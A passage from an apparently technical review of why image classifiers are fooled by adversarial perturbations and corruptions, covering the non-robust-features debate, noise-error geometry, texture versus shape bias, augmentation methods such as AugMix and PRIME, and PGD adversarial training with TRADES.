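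Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and removed fragile features from the data. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response as x in the robust network's last internal layer. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Since the training method was the same both times, the data must account for part of the vulnerability.

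If the feature explanation is right, transferred attacks should also work best between networks that use the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Attacks computed on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Replies to the mislabelled-image experiment

Several researchers responded to Ilyas and colleagues in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on unaltered test images, well above chance, so robust features account for some of the 63.3%. When the labels followed the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, so the harder test shows no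 sign of leakage.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace interprets this as distillation, in which one network's knowledge passes to another through its outputs, and regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case.

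The comparison is weaker for the fixed rule. Wallace's wrong labels depend on the pictures, since a network may label a horse as a frog because of a green background. Under the fixed rule, the experimenters choose the labels in advance, so only the perturbations can carry information from the first network to the second. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the word "distillation" but say, following their own hypothesis, that features pass between the networks.

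Nakkiran's reply shows a clearer limit to the theory, because some perturbations exploit flaws in a single network, which he calls bugs. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately, still gave the right label. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on PGD images scored 23.7% on the correct labels of unaltered test images. A network trained on his images scored 2.5% and gave the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, so it had learned little besides the visible objects.

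His black and white images show one way such flaws arise. He added slight pixel noise to them and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels became so fragile that a perturbation of ε = 0.01 changed almost every answer. The linear classifier could withstand perturbations 90 times as large. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The data contains no fragile patterns, so the fragility came from overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training set.

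Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations use features of the data. They claim that useful features cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not remove all of it. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer and that models learn nothing from training on them, as their account of transfer would predict. The two experiments show that standard attacks find a good deal of real structure in the data, and that a search designed to avoid that structure still succeeds on nearly every image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for perturbations that do not directly use features of the data.

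Nakkiran considers the definition of fragile features empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits artificial cases, such as a robust feature with a useless fragile part added. But those cases can't explain the fixed-rule result, because the attack would change only the useless part.

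The other dispute is about how foreign the patterns are to human vision. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of them are small, predictive parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns should count as features only if they are also enough for learning good general representations of images, as natural image features are.

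### The nearest of many errors

Classifiers also misclassify images with added random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are the nearest of these mistakes to the original image. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image and measure the share μ of noisy copies that the network misclassifies.

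Suppose that the boundary near the image is flat and lies at an L2 distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many values the image has, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The network errs when the number exceeds d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

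d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and d is about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, or 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies an error about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. With only three values, the noise would have a typical length of about 0.17, which is less than d.

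Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a panda to be labelled a miniature poodle in 0.1% of copies, which implies a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the predicted distance to one wrong class may be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error.

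The formula is an approximation that fits the measurements for clean images, but for noisy images there is a theorem. When Gaussian noise is added to an image, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the median distance from the noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the region where the network errs. This median is largest when the boundary of that region is flat. All five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were close to the bound, so moving the errors much further from noisy images would require the networks to make fewer errors in noise. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had earlier explored a related idea on a simple artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

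The formula also explains why two findings about training on random noise seem to conflict. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Goodfellow and colleagues found almost no benefit. In Goodfellow's tests on handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, two networks trained on random noise of up to the same size per pixel had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack, against 89.4% without the noise. In an image of 784 values, an attack that changes every value by ε has an L2 length of 28ε. To keep the boundary that far away, a linear model would need an error rate of Φ(−28) in noise with σ = ε, which is effectively zero. Ford and colleagues measured resistance to much smaller changes. Even a distance of 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, requires an error rate of about three in ten million at σ = 0.1.

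The explanation also fits the finding that several published defences that only masked their gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the picture, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the two kinds of robustness do not rise together in at least one case. A network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

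Even where the formula holds, it only gives the distance to the nearest error for a known error rate in noise. It does not explain why the network makes errors in noise or why another network makes the same mistake.

### The size of the region a network assigns to a class

Most theories concern the boundary near a real photograph. Salvatore and colleagues consider every image that a network would confidently place in a class, including images that look like nothing. They call this set the class's *perceptual manifold*:

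PM = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x, and x can be any image with pixel values from 0 to 1. To sample from the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises p(c | x), until it passes 0.9.

They measure how widely the samples spread with the *participation ratio*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

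d_PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. Variances of 1, 0 and 0 give 1.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap *exponential misalignment* because volume generally grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable steps in each direction, 10 dimensions allow 10¹⁰ images and 3,060 dimensions allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. The network would then confidently label as "cat" a vast number of images that no person would. If the cat region fills almost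 the whole space, every image of a dog is close to an image that the network calls "cat".

Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014, when they gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of pure Gaussian noise. The network assigned some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of them.

The same gap appears in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its region by how closely an image matches a caption. They set the threshold at a similarity of 0.6, twice what natural photographs typically reach with captions such as "an image of a cat". The participation ratio still exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528. A caption of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", so the size of the region depends little on the caption's meaning.

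To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 arises because two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For CIFAR-10 images it is about 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060. The second term covers the remaining gap if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image. In their simulation the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

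A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, which is still large. A perturbation within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.7. The toy formula therefore gives the direction of the effect, but its distances are longer than those attackers find.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Their regions were also further from random noise, with the squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and closely followed those from noise. In the most robust networks, samples from the smallest regions sometimes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, while nearly all others looked like noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

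### Whether high dimension causes the fragility

The correlation across 18 networks does not establish that a large region causes vulnerability, because both quantities come from the same search. The search starts at random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so if a tiny change is enough, every sample stays close to the noise image it started from. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so a value of 3,060 mostly reflects how little the search had to change the images. Short distances may therefore produce the high measured dimension, rather than the other way round. The participation ratio also measures how the samples spread, not how much of the space they fill. In the strict geometric sense, the region has full dimension in every network, because images near a confidently labelled one usually belong to it too.

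The threshold of 0.9 is also harder to reach for robust networks, which typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to the right class of a test image that they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give more than 95%. The search therefore has to change the noise more for robust networks.

Almost all the networks in the comparison had been adversarially trained, which may separately raise robustness and shrink the regions. One of them has a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its participation ratios range from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can be fairly robust while its regions remain very high-dimensional. A direct test would shrink the regions without training on attacks and then measure robust accuracy.

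### Where the explanations agree and where their predictions differ

Most of these explanations can be true together. Ford and colleagues' flat boundary is the linear argument applied close to one image. Non-robust features give a reason why the weights of separately trained networks point in similar fragile directions, which the linear argument does not. A network that relies on such features needs only small changes to become confident of a wrong class, which would also explain the widely spread samples that Salvatore and colleagues measured. They object that fragile features cannot explain why robust networks compress the whole region, but a network that ignores those features would need larger changes from noise, which could produce the same compression.

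The two explanations imply different remedies. If overfitting were the whole cause, cleaner labels and more data would remove the vulnerability. If networks use fragile but useful features, even a network that generalises perfectly to new photographs would remain vulnerable, and the remedy would be to change which features it learns. Ilyas and colleagues' robust training set supports the second explanation for at least part of the effect, because ordinary training on it produced robustness without any change to the network's design.

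The explanations also differ in their predictions about transfer. Perturbations that use features of the data should fool other networks, while those that exploit accidents of one network should not, and Nakkiran's experiment produced both kinds. The relation between noise and distance implies nothing about transfer, but it does imply that a defence which moves the boundary away from most images will also reduce errors in Gaussian noise, unless the boundary is strongly curved. Salvatore and colleagues make the most demanding prediction, that no network will become as robust as human vision until its regions are about as low-dimensional as natural images. A network that matched human robustness with a participation ratio in the thousands would refute this.

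## Why corrupted and restyled images are misclassified, and training against it

Fog and sensor noise cause errors even though they aren't designed to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. A corruption or change of style alters every image in roughly the same way, so it does the most harm when it alters a feature the network relies on for many of its predictions. Researchers have looked for such features mainly in surface texture and fine detail.

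### Texture against shape

A cat has a typical outline and typical fur. In ordinary photographs both indicate the same label, so high accuracy does not show which of them a network uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated outline from texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across the picture.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most likely labels was a cat.

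The whole study had nine experiments, in which 97 observers completed 48,560 trials. People and networks sorted the same pictures into 16 broad categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. People saw each picture briefly, followed by a noise pattern. This was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, since the networks process a picture in a single pass.

The main experiment used 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures. All four networks had classified all the original photographs and textures correctly, so unfamiliarity with the originals can't explain their answers. Ten people took part, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The percentages below cover only answers that matched the shape or the texture. A substantial share matched neither, because some images were hard to recognise.

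| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another ten people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still often named the shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer, so the size of the bias depends partly on how the experimenter makes the images.

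Networks probably rely on texture because it is enough to classify many photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each internal feature depends only on a small patch of the picture. With patches of 9×9 pixels, far too small to contain an outline, the true label was among the five most likely labels for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue in their account of fragile features, so a network doesn't have to learn outlines as well.

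To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture no longer predicts the label in the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet. After training on it, the BagNet reached a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on stylised images, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The same ResNet-50 matched the shape in 81% of its answers to the conflicting images, up from 22%. The network's design therefore does not dictate the bias. A network trained on Open Images, another large dataset, had a similar bias, so ImageNet is not the only dataset that produces it.

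Reliance on texture also explains why a new style causes so many errors. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on stylised images. The network trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on photographs, which was no lower than its score on stylised images. This is less surprising because it had started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

### Low and high spatial frequencies

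Fine detail can be described more precisely than texture, using spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. In a greyscale photograph of a zebra standing in pale grass, the slow change in brightness from the animal to the grass is a low spatial frequency, the stripes are a higher one, and single hairs are among the highest. A row of eight pixels across the animal's edge might have the values 105, 95, 105, 95, 205, 195, 205 and 195. Averaging them in pairs gives 100, 100, 200 and 200, which keeps the edge and loses the hairs.

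Blur and pixelation have this effect on the whole picture. Gaussian noise adds random changes at every frequency. Photographs have much less contrast at high frequencies than at low ones, so the noise hides the hairs long before it hides the zebra. Fog mostly adds a slowly varying haze, a change at low frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped which frequencies matter to a network. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with its own direction and spacing, so they tested the waves one at a time:

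1. They chose a single wave Uᵢⱼ, where i and j fix its direction and spacing, and scaled it to an L2 length of one.
2. They added it to each test image X, giving X + r·v·Uᵢⱼ. The number v sets the strength and r is a random sign.
3. They recorded the network's error rate on these images. To study a layer h inside the network, they instead averaged the change in its output over n images: (1/n) Σ ‖z_h(X) − z_h(X + r·v·Uᵢⱼ)‖.
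4. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the results as a heat map, with one point per frequency.

All the waves are equally strong, so differences on the map come from the network. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises the finding that ordinary networks are sensitive to all but low frequencies, while adversarially trained networks are sensitive to low ones. Networks biased towards low frequencies also do better under high-frequency noise, and the reverse holds for networks biased towards high frequencies.

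Suppressing detail therefore also causes errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned images with a standard denoising filter before classification, the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter slightly blurred images that had no noise, which cancelled out the benefit on noisy ones.

High frequencies in an image carry sharp outlines as well as texture, so a network that uses shape can still depend on detail that blur removes. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on their own set of distortions, and the one trained on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on almost everything except blur. They suggest that the stylised-image network relied on sharp edges, and that the paintings used for stylising had supplied too much fine detail.

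### From AlexNet to recent networks

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative mCE, which measures accuracy lost to corruption, had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. That finding is now out of date. The lower three rows of the table come from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses the same AlexNet baseline.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
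| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50, 2019 test | 76.1% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNet-50, later version | 80.1% | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| MViTv2-L | 85.1% | 41.9 | 53.5 |
| BEiTv2-L | 87.4% | 28.6 | 29.7 |

MViTv2-L and BEiTv2-L are transformers, which divide an image into patches and let the features of each patch depend on all the others. BEiTv2-L dates from 2022 and was trained on a larger version of ImageNet before the standard one. It labels 77.8% of the corrupted images correctly, a higher share than the 2019 ResNet-50 labelled correctly among clean images. ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, already showed signs of progress in 2019, with a relative mCE of 80.1.

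Size explains part of the improvement. Among networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that mCE fell roughly linearly with network size up to about 100 million parameters and hardly at all beyond that. More training data helped less consistently. They also warn that huge web datasets may contain similar corruptions, in which case a low mCE does not show that networks trained on them can handle unfamiliar ones.

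### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images under their original labels. A tilted image of a panda is still labelled "panda", so the loss rises if tilting changes the network's prediction. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are reserved for testing, so designers train with other alterations and hope that the robustness carries over to them.

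It does not always do so. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training, which asks a network for the same output with and without added noise. They tested several noise strengths and weights for this requirement on a ResNet-50, and every combination raised the mCE. AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and others published in 2019, makes a similar demand but applies it to a much wider variety of images:

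1. For each training image, draw three chains of one to three operations. The list has nine: rotation, shear and shift in either direction, automatic contrast, equalisation of brightness levels, posterising (which reduces the number of levels) and solarising (which inverts bright pixels). It leaves out noise and blur because the test contains them.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, and blend the three results using random weights that add up to one.
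3. Blend the outcome with the original image, again using a random weight.
4. Repeat the procedure to get a second mixed image, and run the original and both mixed images through the network.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the three chains turn it into 120, 90 and 150. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 117. If the original then gets a weight of 0.6, the final value is about 107. Several operations in a row can ruin a picture, but blending keeps the result recognisable.

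The loss has two parts:

L = −log p(y | x) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on the original image x with label y. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's probabilities for the original (p) and the two mixed images (p₁ and p₂). The Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p·log(p/M) measures how far p is from M, the mean of the three sets of probabilities, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of this measure over all three sets. It is zero only if the network gives the same probabilities for all three images.

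Suppose there are two classes, and the network assigns the correct one a probability of 90% for the original image, 90% for one mixed image and 60% for the other. The divergence between the three predictions is about 0.06. AugMix multiplies this by λ = 12, which adds about 0.71 to the loss, compared with 0.11 from the cross-entropy. The network can therefore lower its loss far more by making its predictions agree than by raising the correct class's probability for the original.

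PRIME, published by Apostolos Modas and others in 2022, replaces the list of photo-editing operations with three adjustable families of random change:

1. Draw a transformation at random. It may be a filter that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, a smooth warp that bends the picture, or a smooth curve that remaps the colour values. Leaving the picture unchanged is also an option.
2. Apply several of these in a row to make one altered copy, and make further copies in the same way.
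3. Blend the copies with the original using random weights that add up to one.
4. Train on the result with ordinary cross-entropy, to which the consistency term from AugMix can be added.

PRIME's designers limited the strength and roughness of each change, then chose the most varied random distribution within those limits, known as the maximum-entropy distribution. Wang and colleagues attribute PRIME's success to this choice. In the results they collected for ResNet-50, PRIME has an mCE of 57.5 and a clean accuracy of 77%, compared with 76.7 and 76% for ordinary training. AugMix combined with stylised images has an mCE of 64.9, but clean accuracy falls to 74.8%. These figures come from the methods' own papers, and the networks were not all trained in the same way.

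Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare several methods more evenly by training ResNet-50 with each on the same 90-epoch schedule (an epoch is one pass through the training set). AugMix lowered mCE from 76.7 to 72.8, but this run probably lacked the consistency term, because they used PyTorch's standard AugMix module, which only mixes the images. Two simpler methods did better. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 71.7, and TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation per image, reached 70.3. A recipe that combined several augmentations with 600 epochs of training reached 66.5 and raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%.

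### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Stylised training makes networks rely more on shape and can also make them more robust to corruption. Geirhos and colleagues link the two effects because noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Their appendix contains a test of this idea. The accuracies on corrupted images in the table are calculated from the reported corruption errors and AlexNet's published error rates.

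| ResNet-50 trained on | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 39% |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 39% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 45% |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 42% |

The network trained only on stylised images matched the shape in 81% of its answers, but it was no more accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. Corruption reduced its accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network, but it was also much less accurate on uncorrupted images, so it had less accuracy to lose. If relying on shape were what mattered, this network should have done best. The network trained on both photographs and stylised images did best instead, which fits the view that stylised images help because they add variety.

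*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tests this systematically and reaches the same conclusion. It finds that more shape bias does not predict more corruption robustness and is mostly an unrelated by-product. On this account, stylisation is just a strong augmentation that encourages robust features, whether or not they relate to shape.

The main evidence on the other side is a correlation. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) measured a shape bias of 26% for ResNet-50 and 55% for a large vision transformer, and found that mCE generally fell as shape bias rose. But these networks also differ in design and training, and either could improve both measures. The way shape bias is measured also matters. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), scores based on how well a network performs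 on separate cues ranked networks much as corruption tests did, but one kind of conflicting-cue test could not predict robustness to filtering that removes low frequencies.

The relationship can even reverse. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks trained with various augmentations usually became more robust to style changes but less robust to noise as their shape bias rose. Averaging the results of both kinds of test could hide this difference.

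Raising shape bias without augmentation would be a cleaner experiment. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) does this by keeping only the network's strongest activations, but it focuses on robustness to misleading textures, not to noise or fog. Some researchers still pursue shape bias as a defence, as in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025).

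The texture bias itself is also in doubt. When shape and texture conflict, a network's answer shows which cue it favours, but not how much it needs either one. A network that could recognise 90% of objects by shape alone and 95% by texture alone might always answer with the texture, yet still classify most objects correctly without it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) therefore suppresses one cue at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It finds that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias but rely strongly on local shape. Networks for medical images relied more evenly on shape, texture and colour, while those for satellite and aerial images depended heavily on texture.

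According to the paper, suppression never removes a cue completely, so this method's results are uncertain too. The two findings are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. A small piece of outline, such as the tip of an ear, could count as local shape in one experiment and remain as part of the texture in the other. Both findings are consistent with networks that use small parts of objects and little information about how the parts fit together.

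### Robust pathways inside the network

Shape and texture are categories that people find natural, and the features that matter for corruption may not fit either. Yang and colleagues look for robust features by measuring them. They define a pathway as the route from the picture to the responses of a single filter, and compute its sensitivity to a corruption h as

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

where x is the picture, h(x) the corrupted picture, and z and ẑ the filter's responses to them. If fog changes the picture by 10 units and the responses by 2, D is 0.2. A pathway is robust if its average D over many pictures is below a chosen threshold γ.

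In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from the early layers to the deeper ones under every corruption tested, including noise and fog. Yang and colleagues think this is because deeper features depend on larger parts of the image, which a corruption such as fog changes as a whole. A low D does not make a feature useful, since a filter that always gave the same response would have a D of zero but contain no information.

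They therefore tested whether the robust pathways help. They ranked the pathways in the first layer by D, switched off either the more robust or the less robust half, and fitted a new final layer on clean images. With the more robust half left on, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller for all 15 corruptions. A smaller gap can also result from lower clean accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than a rise in accuracy on corrupted images would be.

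Their training method, Suppress and Diversify (S&D), works on the first stage of the network:

1. During the first five epochs, compare the filters' responses to clean images and to copies with altered contrast and added noise. The score rewards similar responses and also rises with each epoch, on the assumption that later filters tell classes apart better.
2. Keep the highest-scoring set of filters, then discard the less robust half of it.
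3. Fill the gaps with altered copies of the remaining filters. Each copy has its channels shuffled and is then flipped or transposed.
4. Fix these filters and train the rest of the network as usual.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 without and with S&D. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
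|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% → 74.9% | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Mixup | 76.7% → 74.9% | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% → 75.3% | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| 600-epoch recipe | 80.7% → 79.5% | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |

S&D lowers mCE on ImageNet-C by 2.6 to 5 points in every row, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. On the less familiar corruptions, the gain is at most 1.2 points, and it disappears with AugMix and TrivialAugment. The contrast changes and noise used to select the filters resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C, which may explain part of the difference. Within ImageNet-C, the error on pixelation fell from 80.7 to 54.7 with the 600-epoch recipe, while the errors on snow, fog and brightness rose.

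It is less clear that the gain comes from choosing robust pathways. On ResNet-18, selection alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 34.8%. In another comparison, adding random noise to the filters' weights worked about as well as flipping and shuffling them (35.3% against 35.6%). Across eight training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the full method scored between 34.2% and 37.6%. Every run beat the 32.9% baseline, so the overall gain seems real, but the scores varied by much more than the 0.6 points credited to selection.

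The position of the change mattered more. Accuracy was 34.8% when Yang and colleagues applied S&D to the first stage. The gain shrank as they moved S&D deeper, and at the deepest position accuracy fell to 30.6%, below the baseline. They conclude that the network should stabilise its features before fragile ones spread to later layers. In tests with 100 ImageNet classes, four other designs, including small transformers, improved their mCE by only 0.5 to 1.0 points on average.

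The method's gains on simulated corruption also did not always carry over to real bad weather. Yang and colleagues applied it to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. One of these, Mask2Former, gained 6.3 points on the standard accuracy score for artificially corrupted scenes but lost 0.2 points on real scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. Another, GCNet, gained 3.5 points on the corrupted scenes and 3.8 on the real ones.

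## Adversarial training: how it works and how far it scales

Adversarial training searches for the alteration of each training image that most worsens the current network's predictions, then trains on the altered image, whereas data augmentation alters images at random. Bunzel calls it the most widely studied family of defences, and every network near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard uses it.

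### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average loss after the worst allowed perturbation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A perfect solution would guarantee that no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label, provided the loss is small even at the worst δ. Actual training gives no such guarantee, because PGD only approximates the maximum.

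One training step on CIFAR-10, with settings typical of recent work, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 images and add to each a random perturbation within the limit of 8/255.
2. With the parameters fixed, run ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, and clip the result to the limit after every step.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, under their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters the opposite way.
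5. Discard the attacked images. The network has changed, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

The earlier two-measurement example of fragile features shows what step 4 does. In that example, the attack changed a typical image of the first class to a = 1 and b = −0.05. Training on this attacked image raises the weight on a, which still points to the right class, and lowers the weight on b, which now points to the wrong one. Training on the unaltered image would have raised both weights.

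Mądry and colleagues found that the attack's loss levels off after a small number of steps, which suggests that ten can be enough. Runs from different starting points ended far apart but with similar losses, so it makes little difference to the training which of these perturbations the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training needs larger networks. The decision boundary has to avoid a whole box of perturbed images around each training image, which makes it more complicated.

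### What the attack costs

Training compute can be measured in units of one forward pass, in which the network computes its output for a batch. The backward pass that yields the parameter gradient takes about two units, so an ordinary training step takes about three. Each PGD step takes two units, one for a forward pass and one for the gradient with respect to the pixels alone. Ten PGD steps followed by a training step on the altered images therefore take 23 units, nearly eight times as many as an ordinary step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count 27 units, nine times the ordinary number, because their loss also uses the unaltered images.

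Replacing the ten steps with a single FGSM step would reduce the computation to about five units, but this kind of training can collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255 had a robust accuracy of 74.7% under AutoAttack. With a limit of 12/255, its clean accuracy was still 80.2%, but its robust accuracy was zero. A modified one-step method avoided the collapse at 12/255 and reached a robust accuracy of 32.1%, with a clean accuracy of 71.1%.

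### TRADES and the loss of clean accuracy

TRADES, a loss function that Hongyang Zhang and others published in 2019, has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

L = −log p(y | x) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities before and after the attack, p(x) and p(x + δ). The attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises this divergence.

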